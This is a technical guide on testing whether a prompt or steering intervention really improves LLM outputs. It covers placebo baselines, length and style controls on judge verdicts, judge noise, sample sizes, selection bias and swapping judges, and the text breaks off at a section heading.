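The plain baseline also needs checking, whether the intervention is a prompt or a steering vector, because a model can score low just by formatting its answers wrongly. On *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.1% and the tuned version 50.0%, mainly because the base model did not put its answers in the required format. A prompt that fixed only the format could greatly raise that score without making the model any better at spotting fake news. The base version of Qwen3-8B scored 61.1%, close to the trained version's 63.6%, so the same prompt would have far fewer formatting errors to fix.

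A test of self-revision or best-of-N sampling needs to give the baseline as many attempts as the intervention, since a second try can succeed by luck. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested several kinds of feedback on failed programs, and none did better than letting the model start over the same number of times.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) turns these comparisons into a two-step rule. An intervention must first beat the untreated baseline and then beat its placebo. In that study, small coding models had four attempts at each of 40 hard problems. Prompts containing information about past errors led to 10 solutions, while placebos with the same layout led to 12. An intervention that passes only the first step may still be worth using, but the developer has no evidence that its content matters, and a shorter or simpler prompt may work as well.

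## How much of the gain is length and formatting?

Length alone can produce a large judged gain. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues ran AlpacaEval three times on each of six models: with no added instruction, with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be as concise as the question allowed. GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and baseline, so it scored exactly 50% with no added instruction. The table gives the results for four of the models. The columns marked "controlled" use length control, which estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

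| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Usual | Usual, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its judged win rate by 14.3 points, but only 1.6 points of that gain remained after controlling for length. Mixtral's gain of 6.3 points disappeared, while Claude 2.1 kept 5.0 of its 8.7 points. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether Claude's detailed answers were really better or the correction missed part of the effect of length.

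Longer answers still tend to win. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The winning and losing summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. But a longer summary may cover more of the article, and the newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests penalised padding. No single correction fits every judge, so developers have to estimate the effect of length from their own judge's verdicts.

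### Length control, term by term

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up several influences on a verdict and converts the total into the probability that the judge prefers the tested answer. The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a total of zero means a 50% probability.

log-odds = θ + φ × tanh(Δ*L* ÷ *s*) + ψ × γ

The system term, θ, is the difference in strength between the tested system and the baseline, and is the same for every question. In the length term, Δ*L* is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across the questions. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so each extra word counts for less as the difference in length grows. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. In the difficulty term, γ measures how hard the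 question is for the baseline, and ψ measures how differently that difficulty affects the two systems.

Take one question and leave difficulty out. Suppose θ is 0.1, φ is 0.8 and the new answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's:

0.1 + 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.71

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−0.71) ≈ 67%

Setting the length difference to zero leaves only the 0.1, which corresponds to a predicted win probability of 52.5%. The tested system still has a slight edge, but length accounted for most of its lead. Averaging such predictions over all 805 questions gives the length-controlled win rate.

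Dubois and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty once, from the whole leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports the method, though with so few models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

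A developer could exploit such a correction by leaving intact the few answers that beat a baseline answer of about the same length and truncating all the others to a few characters. The truncated answers lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

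The safeguard is a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the system term first and only what remains to length. With this penalty, the truncated answers still scored 12.2%, more than three times the raw figure, so a length-controlled score should be reported with the raw score and the average lengths.

Instructions about length can still change the length-controlled score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow length limits scored between 23% and 29%, depending on the limit it was given. Arena-Hard v2.0 also has a built-in length control. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained with a new method scored 20.40 on the hard prompts before this correction and 17.30 after it. A version trained for quality alone scored 16.60 after the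 correction.

### Arena's style control

Arena applies the same idea to human votes, and controls for formatting as well as length. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, introduced style control in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*. The method added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold phrases and lists.

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

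Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers' values on one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalised so that the coefficients are comparable. The division makes the difference relative, so a difference of 20 tokens becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

LMSYS fitted the model three times with different sets of features:

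| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, one normalised unit of extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of extra lists raises it to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, probably because longer answers also contain more lists. A coefficient can therefore include the effect of a feature that the regression omits.

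Style control changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini only to 8th, so formatting affected its position even though the formatting coefficients are small. A model's gain from a feature depends on both the coefficient and how much its answers differ from its rivals' in that feature.

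Arena later also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorts tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that these votes come partly from users who typed requests such as "Roast me". A harsh tone is part of a good answer to such requests, but a correction for tone would discount it.

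The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena made uncorrected scores the default on its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes. A correction fitted to general questions may be wrong for a medical assistant or a coding tool.

Arena's coefficients reflect its voters' preferences, and an LLM judge can have much stronger preferences about formatting. *Judging the Judges* gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The human sample is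 tiny, but the gap is wide enough that a developer who corrected one of those four judges with Arena's coefficients would probably correct too little.

### Matching the length of the answers

Regression estimates how the comparison would have come out if the answers had been similar in length. A developer can also run that comparison directly by giving the judge answers of similar length.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) built AdapAlpaca to control for length. It compares each tested answer with a reference answer from the same length band. To make the references, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 questions five times, aiming for 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000.

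These reference sets also show how the judge responds to length, since the same model wrote them all and only the requested length changed. Hu and colleagues compared each set with AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers, which average 364 words.

| Average length in words | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
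| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate rose by 50 points between the shortest set and the 708-word set, then fell. Length control flattened the win rate over most of this range, but the longest answers scored only 36.2%. Few of those answers can have been close in length to the baseline's, so the regression had little data for estimating the win rate at equal length.

Hu and colleagues also raised win rates with a prompt alone. In their "Quality Enhancement" prompt, they asked for a relevant, logical, accurate and richly detailed answer. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 70.2% and GPT-3.5's from 15.5% to 29.9%. In a second prompt, "Detailed", they asked only for comprehensive answers, which makes it a useful control. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores with each prompt and the verdicts of 25 human raters from the technology industry.

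| Measure | Concise | Detailed | Quality Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, usual baseline | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| Judge, length-matched references | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| People, usual baseline | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| People, length-matched references | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |

Most of Quality Enhancement's gain came from asking for detail, which alone produced 15.8 of the 20.2 points. If the two prompts produced answers of similar length, the rest of its wording added at most the other 4.4 points. With length-matched references, Quality Enhancement's lead over Detailed shrank to 2.4 points with the judge and 2.9 with people, so the extra wording may have helped a little.

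Any developer can use this kind of control. It has to match the length of the answers, unlike the placebo prompts in the previous section, which matched the length of the prompt. The developer writes a plain request for fuller answers, adjusts it until their average length is within a few per cent of the intervention's, and has the judge compare the two sets. If the intervention also adds headings and lists, the control should request them too. If the judge prefers the intervention's answers, that shows the intervention does something that a request for longer, similarly formatted answers does not.

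AdapAlpaca's length matching can be loose, because answers of 210 and 390 words fall into the same band. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the references and judged the answers, so it may have favored its own writing. References in different bands may also differ in quality, since a model may pad to reach 900 words or cut something useful to stay under 200.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

Matching the answers' lengths doesn't remove differences in tone or layout. To remove them, a developer can have a third model rewrite both answers under the same instructions, for example to use plain paragraphs and a neutral tone while keeping every claim. The judge then compares the rewritten answers. If the gain disappears, style probably produced it, unless the rewriting also removed content.

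*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this approach on self-preference by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in one shared style, either attractive or humorous, before the models judged them again. Llama-3.1-8B's measured self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% with the attractive style, and the tuned Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4% to 5.9% with the humorous style. The remaining self-preference may come from the content or from traces of style that survived the rewriting.

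Both answers need rewriting, even if only one looks ornate, because the rewriting model makes changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem in reward models, which score answers during training. To measure the effect of length, it has a model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the short version again. It compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both texts contain the model's unrequested changes. The resulting estimates differed markedly from those made by comparing an original with a single rewrite.

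*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, the largest such test of LLM judges in 2026, built from 600 research ideas in published papers. DeepSeek-V3 produced 15 versions of each idea. Some changed only the presentation, by adding words, confidence, grand claims or talk of applications. Others changed the substance, by removing support, introducing a logical flaw or adding real information. The rest changed both, for example by presenting a hollow idea in visionary language. The judges scored one idea at a time for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

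Ji and colleagues measured the effect of style as the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a neutral paraphrase. Across four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature, the effect averaged 0.57 points. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.19 points, which is partly reasonable because wording affects clarity. But feasibility scores also changed by 0.70 points, although the project had not changed. Because the measure ignores direction, it includes some ordinary variation between scorings.

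The same judges were poor at recognising substance. When two versions differed in substance, the better one received the higher score only 50% of the time. When a sound idea in plain language competed with a weak idea in persuasive language, the sound one scored higher 55% of the time. (A tie counts as a failure, so 50% doesn't mean that the judges were guessing.)

Ji and colleagues asked the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, but all three results barely changed. They then had another LLM describe each idea's style and tell the judge how to allow for it. The sound idea now beat the persuasive one 85% of the time, but the effect of style on scores rose to 1.00 point. Ji and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection. The judges may have started to penalise the styles they had previously rewarded.

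A judge can also seem unaffected by style because it gives everything nearly the same score. OpenReviewer, a model tuned for scientific reviewing, changed its scores by only 0.08 points in one setting, but it never scored the better idea higher. Any test of rewritten answers should include a few pairs in which one answer is clearly better. If the judge doesn't score those answers higher, its stable scores across styles are little evidence that it is judging quality.

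Human annotators checked 240 SciStyleBench rewrites that were meant to change only style. They found the substance intact in 92.5% and the quality unchanged in 89.7%, or 82.5% for the most promotional style. A developer who uses this method should check a sample for lost facts. The judges in the study were mostly small or mid-sized open models, so stronger judges may do better.

Some style changes have no visible effect. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared versions of scientific papers in native-sounding and non-native English. With its default prompt, an LLM reviewer preferred the native version in 17% of comparisons and the non-native version in 21%, and called the rest ties. When prompted to give weight to linguistic style, it preferred the native version in 44% and the non-native version in 10%. The second result makes the first more convincing because it shows that the versions differed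 enough for the reviewer to detect.

### What adjustment removes and what it leaves in

Researchers disagree about whether length control removes a bias or part of the quality. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted way for the system to affect the verdict, and remove its effect. Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, which people also value. In their data, the length-controlled win rate for Quality Enhancement was 17.3 points below the human win rate, while the raw win rate was only 3.5 points above it.

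However, the 17.3 points overstate the problem. The length-controlled figure estimates the result at equal length, but those raters compared answers of unequal length, and human raters often like length and polish too. A fairer comparison is with the raters who saw length-matched references. Against their verdicts, length control still overcorrected, but by much less. Its figure was 9.5 points too low for Quality Enhancement, 1.9 too low for Detailed and 5.6 too high for Concise.

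Suppose a user asks how to change a car tyre and the original answer omits loosening the nuts before jacking up the car. A prompt that gets the model to include this step makes the answer both longer and better, so setting the lengths equal subtracts some of the improvement. LMSYS similarly says that step-by-step explanations can make answers to reasoning questions both longer and better. Judges can recognise this kind of improvement. When *Judging the Judges* paired complete answers with truncated ones, each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of cases.

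This error is most likely when the original answers are too short, or when the intervention is meant to make them more thorough. It is less likely when the originals are already complete and the new answers mostly add repetition, introductions and summaries. A developer can tell the two cases apart by listing the facts or steps a good answer needs and counting how many each version contains. If the count rises with length, at least part of the raw gain is a real improvement.

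The opposite error comes from features that the regression omits. If a prompt adds flattery without changing length or formatting, style control doesn't correct for it, and the system term includes its whole effect as if it were quality. This is likely with interventions aimed at tone or personality, with worked examples in a distinctive voice, and with steering vectors, whose side effects on style are hard to predict. Adding features to the regression helps only if someone has thought of the right ones. Rewriting both answers can remove features that nobody has listed, but only if the rewriting model smooths them out.

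With human scores, one can remove only the excess credit a judge gives for length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) subtracts the average human score from the judge's score for each answer, then checks whether the difference grows with length. In its demonstration, the judge gave 0.23 points too many for each additional standard deviation of length, even though its agreement and consistency had looked good. The data were simulated with this bias built in, so the result shows that the check can find such a bias but is not evidence that real judges have one of this size. The check also treats people's own preference for length as correct.

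### Applying the regression to one intervention

A developer with a single prompt to test needs a smaller model than AlpacaEval's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) provides an early example. It fitted a logistic regression to human preferences between two systems, using the ratio of their answer lengths, and predicted the win rate at a ratio of 1. For an on/off comparison, the equation becomes:

log-odds = θ + φ × tanh(Δ*L* ÷ *s*) + γ₁*z*₁ + …

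Here Δ*L* is the length with the intervention minus the length without it. The *z* terms cover any formatting features and are not centered on their averages, so zero still means no difference. The equation omits the difficulty term because estimating it requires verdicts on many systems. The adjusted win rate is the probability that corresponds to θ alone.

1. Have the judge compare the two answers to each question directly, in both orders. Subtracting two length-controlled AlpacaEval scores is less clean, because AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each version and equalises each with the baseline's length, not with the other version's.
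2. Choose the features before looking at the verdicts. With a few hundred questions, length and one or two formatting counts are enough.
3. Count each question as one observation, even though it has two verdicts, and enter a tie as 0.5.
4. Report the raw win rate, the adjusted one, the coefficients and the average length of each set.

In the earlier example, the new prompt won 59% of 100 questions. Suppose its answer was longer on 70 of them, where it won 65%, and shorter on the other 30, where it won 45%. Giving the two groups equal weight yields a "length-balanced" win rate of 55%, so the judged gain falls from nine points to five. This is a rougher correction than the regression. With only 30 questions in one group, the 55% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Dubois and colleagues also found the length-balanced win rate much easier to exploit by truncating answers than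 their own method.

Both calculations fail if the new answers are always longer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that unless each system gives some short and some long answers, the data contain no evidence about the result at equal length. The paper reports a suspected case from its own experiments, in which training lengthened answers by 1,883 characters on average. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score was surprisingly high compared with the same model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers.

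Suppose every new answer is longer by about the same amount, so that the tanh part is always 0.76. A system term of 0.1 with a length coefficient of 0.8 predicts a 67% win rate, and so does a system term of 0.71 with no length effect. We can't tell from the data which is right, but the adjusted win rate is 52.5% in the first case and 67% in the second. AlpacaEval's guard against truncation pushes the fit towards the smaller length coefficient, which would leave a false gain in the score if the extra length produced the wins.

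*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers. To test a single intervention this way, the developer generates four sets of answers, using the original system with and without a request for more detail, and the new system with and without a request to be brief. The judge can then compare the two systems' short answers and their long ones. If the new system wins at both lengths, length can't explain its advantage. If it wins only when the answers are long, the improvement may depend on having room to add something useful, and the developer should read those pairs to see what the extra words contain.

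## Is the gain larger than the judge's own noise?

A gain that remains after controlling for length and style can still be due to chance. The judge may give a different verdict on the same two answers on a second run, and another set of prompts would have produced a different total. A developer can measure the noise in the verdicts by repeating the judging, and can estimate the noise from the choice of prompts with a short formula.

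### What changes when nothing changes

Yorke took 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0 and one fixed pair of answers to each, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders under eight sets of instructions. These combined three choices:

- Arena-Hard's own criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict label alone
- no description of the task, or a sentence describing it as coding assistance

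Yorke ran the default instructions three times and each of the other seven sets twice, all on one day, with the same version of the judge at temperature 0.

Under the default instructions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in three runs. The totals differ by about a point, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. This test–retest disagreement occurs even at temperature 0, possibly because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests on its hardware, although Yorke did not test the cause.

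Totals can stay stable even when individual verdicts change, because most of the changes cancel out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If each change had been a coin toss, the two counts would have differed by about eight on average, so a difference of seven is unremarkable.

Most changes were also small. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other, and the other changes were into or out of a tie. When the judge had scored a pair as equal, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for the pairs with the clearest winners.

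A total across prompts is much safer to use than a list of the prompts on which an intervention helped. In one programming task, the default judge rated a program that failed all three worked examples in the prompt decisively better than one that passed them. A repeat three months later reversed the verdict.

### Subtracting test–retest disagreement

Suppose a developer changes the judge's instructions and 27% of outcomes change. Most of them might have changed anyway. Yorke therefore calculates an excess:

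excess = share changed between the two set-ups − average of their own test–retest disagreements

If the two sets of instructions gave every prompt the same chances of a win, loss and tie, the expected excess would be zero. For the accuracy-first criteria, the excess is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) ÷ 2, or about 6.7 points.

| Change to the default instructions | Change in total | Outcomes changed | Test–retest disagreement after the change | Excess |
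|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Verdict label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |

Asking the judge for only the label, without reasoning, lowered the total by 4.09 points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. That version also dropped several other instructions, including the one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. A developer who edited the judge's instructions between the baseline and intervention runs could create or hide a gain of this size.

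The label-only judge was also the more repeatable of the two, but as Norman and colleagues found, a repeatable judge can still be biased.

Changing the judge model can also alter many verdicts while barely changing the total. In an earlier set of runs in May, switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the total by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of the outcomes. GPT-4.1's agreement (kappa) was 0.435 with Gemini and 0.549 with Claude, compared with 0.763 between its own reruns.

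Other judges can be much more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reran four judges ten times at temperature 0, and the chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Yorke's 21.2% is higher partly because the two models were chosen to be close in strength, and because each outcome combines two verdicts. A developer can't assume any of these rates applies to their own judge and needs to rerun it to find out.

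Anyone who relies on verdicts for individual prompts, for example to list the prompts an intervention made worse, needs to repeat each comparison many times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, it took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

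### How many prompts are enough?

Even a perfectly repeatable judge would give a different total on different prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's result and the true one, then follows from the win rate *p* and the number of prompts *n*:

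standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of a 55% win rate on 500 prompts is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 50.6% to 59.4%. The interval for a judged gain of five points on all 500 Arena-Hard prompts therefore only just excludes zero.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. A margin of 2.5 points requires about 1,540:

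1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.025² ≈ 1,540

The 0.25 is the largest value of *p*(1 − *p*), which occurs at a win rate of 50%. Even with 1,540 prompts, a true gain of 2.5 points would reach significance only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured gain below the true one as often as above it. Detecting that gain 80% of the time requires about 3,140 prompts.

The formula overstates the margin of error when there are ties, because half-wins vary less than wins and losses. The developer should instead calculate the standard deviation of the per-prompt scores (1, 0.5 or 0) and divide it by √*n* to get the standard error. In the running example of 48 wins, 22 ties and 30 losses, the 59% win rate has a margin of 8.5 points. The interval runs from 50.5% to 67.5%, so the gain is probably real but could be tiny.

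These intervals already include the judge's random noise, which adds to the spread of the per-prompt scores, so test–retest disagreement doesn't need to be added separately. But the intervals assume that the prompts are independent, so ten paraphrases of one question can't count as ten prompts. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger on a real benchmark.

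### Use the same prompts, and count each one once

Both versions have to answer the same prompts, because otherwise one may get easier questions. Direct comparison of the two versions guarantees this, but the developer has to ensure it when the judge marks answers one at a time or compares each version with a fixed baseline.

Using the same prompts for both versions of the model also narrows the confidence interval, provided the developer subtracts the two scores prompt by prompt and calculates the standard error from those differences. Suppose each version's scores, out of ten, have a standard deviation of 2, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. With 500 prompts, the gain has a margin of error of about 0.14 points if both versions answer the same prompts, and 0.25 if each answers a different 500. A gain of 0.2 would be statistically significant only in the first case.

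When a developer judges 100 prompts five times each, the right procedure is to average the five verdicts on each prompt, then calculate the standard error across the 100 averages. The reruns produce 500 verdicts but no new prompts, so the verdicts are not 500 independent observations. In the running example, treating them as independent would shrink the margin from 8.5 points to 3.8, even if every rerun had repeated the first verdict and added no information.

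Judging the same answers again doesn't show how much the score would change if the model generated new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the models' answers, and finds that answer noise is usually larger when models are compared on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result when the analysis didn't pair the two models' results by question. Pairing them reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question reduced it to between 2 and 4.

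### The cost of trying many variants

A useless prompt has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better at the usual 95% level, and the same chance of looking significantly worse. If a developer tries 20 useless prompts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The variants usually share the same test questions and baseline, so their results are correlated and this figure is somewhat lower. A stricter significance threshold can bring it back to 2.5%, but the winner's score will still be too high. With 100 test questions and no ties, the best of 20 independent useless prompts would win about 59% of the time on average, the same as the prompt in the running example. With 500 questions, it would win about 54% of the time.

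Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. With 16 items to select on, GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, appeared to gain 18.8 points at sorting bank customers' questions, but the real gain was 1.2. Fixed rules scored all these answers, and an LLM judge's random errors would probably increase the overstatement.

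Selection can also reverse a conclusion. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used random search to tune prompts for 11 models on law questions, with four budgets per model. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it gave the right answer about whether tuning had beaten the default in only 15 of 44 cases. Part of the discrepancy arises because their reference score averages over the shortlisted prompts instead of taking the best one.

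The remedy is a fresh set of prompts for the winner:

1. Set aside the final prompts before trying any variants.
2. Choose the winner on the other prompts and stop editing it.
3. Run the winner and the original system once on the final prompts, and report that gain with its interval.

If the result disappoints and the developer tries another variant on the same final prompts, those prompts are no longer fresh. The final set must also be large. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average overstatement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. They calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Fresh prompts correct only for luck, because a variant that won by exploiting the judge's biases will win the same way on new questions.

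### Where extra budget helps most

A developer can spend extra money on more prompts, more answers to each prompt or more judging. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, estimated how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench conversations ten times each, and the same five models scored every answer. Zhu and colleagues model each score as a sum:

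score = model's average + prompt effect + answer effect + judge effect + remainder

The judge effect is how far a judge's average score is above or below the panel's. The remainder combines random noise with any tendency of a judge to be harsher on some prompts than on others. The table gives the variances for GPT-5.2's scores, first for a single score and then for the average over 80 prompts, with one answer per prompt and the same judge scoring every answer.

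| Source | Variance of one score | Contribution to the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.634 | 0.008 |
| Answers | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Judge | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Remainder | 0.564 | 0.007 |

Averaging over 80 prompts divides every source of variance by 80 except the judge, because the same judge scores them all. The choice of judge therefore accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the average for each of the five models. Adding more prompts or answers does not reduce the variance that comes from the judge. When a single judge picked the best of the five models, it disagreed with the full panel about half the time, whether it scored 5 answers per prompt or 50.

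For an absolute score, extra budget should go to more judges. But when testing an intervention, a judge's general leniency cancels out of the gain, leaving the variation from prompts, answers and the remainder. The best way to reduce this variation is to use more distinct prompts, because each new prompt also brings a new answer and a new judgment, which reduces all three sources. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, collecting 80 answers from 40 prompts instead of 80 prompts would raise the variance of GPT-5.2's average by about half, even with the judge effect removed.

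In a paired comparison, a hard question lowers both scores, which makes the prompt effect smaller, so using fewer prompts would do less harm. Once the developer runs out of suitable prompts, the next best use of the money is to generate several new answers to each. Having the same judge reread the same answers usually helps least. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models on Arena-Hard, and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. Averaging each verdict over ten reruns did not reduce that number.

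CyclicJudge uses several judges without increasing the total number of judgments. The judges take turns, so with five judges and 500 prompts each judge scores 100, and their differences in leniency cancel out in the average. With five judgments per prompt on MT-Bench, this reduced the variance of the average by 27–40% compared with picking a judge at random each time. To test an intervention, the developer should shuffle the prompts first and have the same judge score both versions of each one. Taking turns cancels only differences in the judges' average leniency, and any bias that all five share remains.

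## Does the gain survive a change of judge?

Using more prompts and repeating verdicts reduces noise but doesn't remove a judge's consistent preferences. A judge that overvalues bulleted lists on 100 prompts will overvalue them on 1,000. A judge swap tests for such preferences by having a different model judge the same answers. If the gain came from a preference specific to the first judge, it should shrink or vanish under the second.

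### Running a judge swap

Only the judge should change. The developer reuses the exact text of both sets of answers, because newly generated answers would vary for reasons unrelated to the judge. The developer also gives the new judge the same instructions, shows it every pair in both orders, and uses the same rule to turn its verdicts into wins, losses and ties.

The program that reads the verdicts has to work equally well for both judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran debates between judges and recorded the verdicts with a program that counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. They did not log how often this happened, so they could not attribute the large shifts they measured to the debates.

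The second judge should come from a different developer than the first and, if possible, than the model under test. A judge from a different developer can still be biased, however. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour "student" models trained on data written by a model related to the judge. A GPT judge is therefore a poor independent check on a model trained on GPT's answers, even if another company released that model.

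A weak second judge can miss a real improvement. Before switching judges, the developer can test the new one on about twenty pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, for example because the other is missing its second half, and reject the judge if it often picks the worse answer.

The developer also needs to set the rule for success in advance. A common rule is that both judges must favour the new answers, each with a 95% interval entirely above 50%. This rule misses more real gains than either judge would alone. If each judge would detect a real gain 80% of the time and their noise were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Because the judges assess the same answers, their noise is partly shared, so the true figure lies between 64% and 80%.

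Suppose that on 500 prompts the first judge gives the new answers a 58% win rate and the second gives them 53%. If the per-prompt scores (1, 0.5 or 0) have a standard deviation of 0.45, each win rate has a margin of error of 3.9 points. The second judge's interval runs from 49.1% to 56.9%, which includes 50%, so the gain doesn't survive the change of judge. But this alone doesn't show that the judges disagree. To test that, the developer subtracts one judge's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the margin of error for the average difference. If the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5, that margin is also 3.9 points, so the five-point difference is probably real and part of the gain depended on the first judge.

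### A test of the method on human votes

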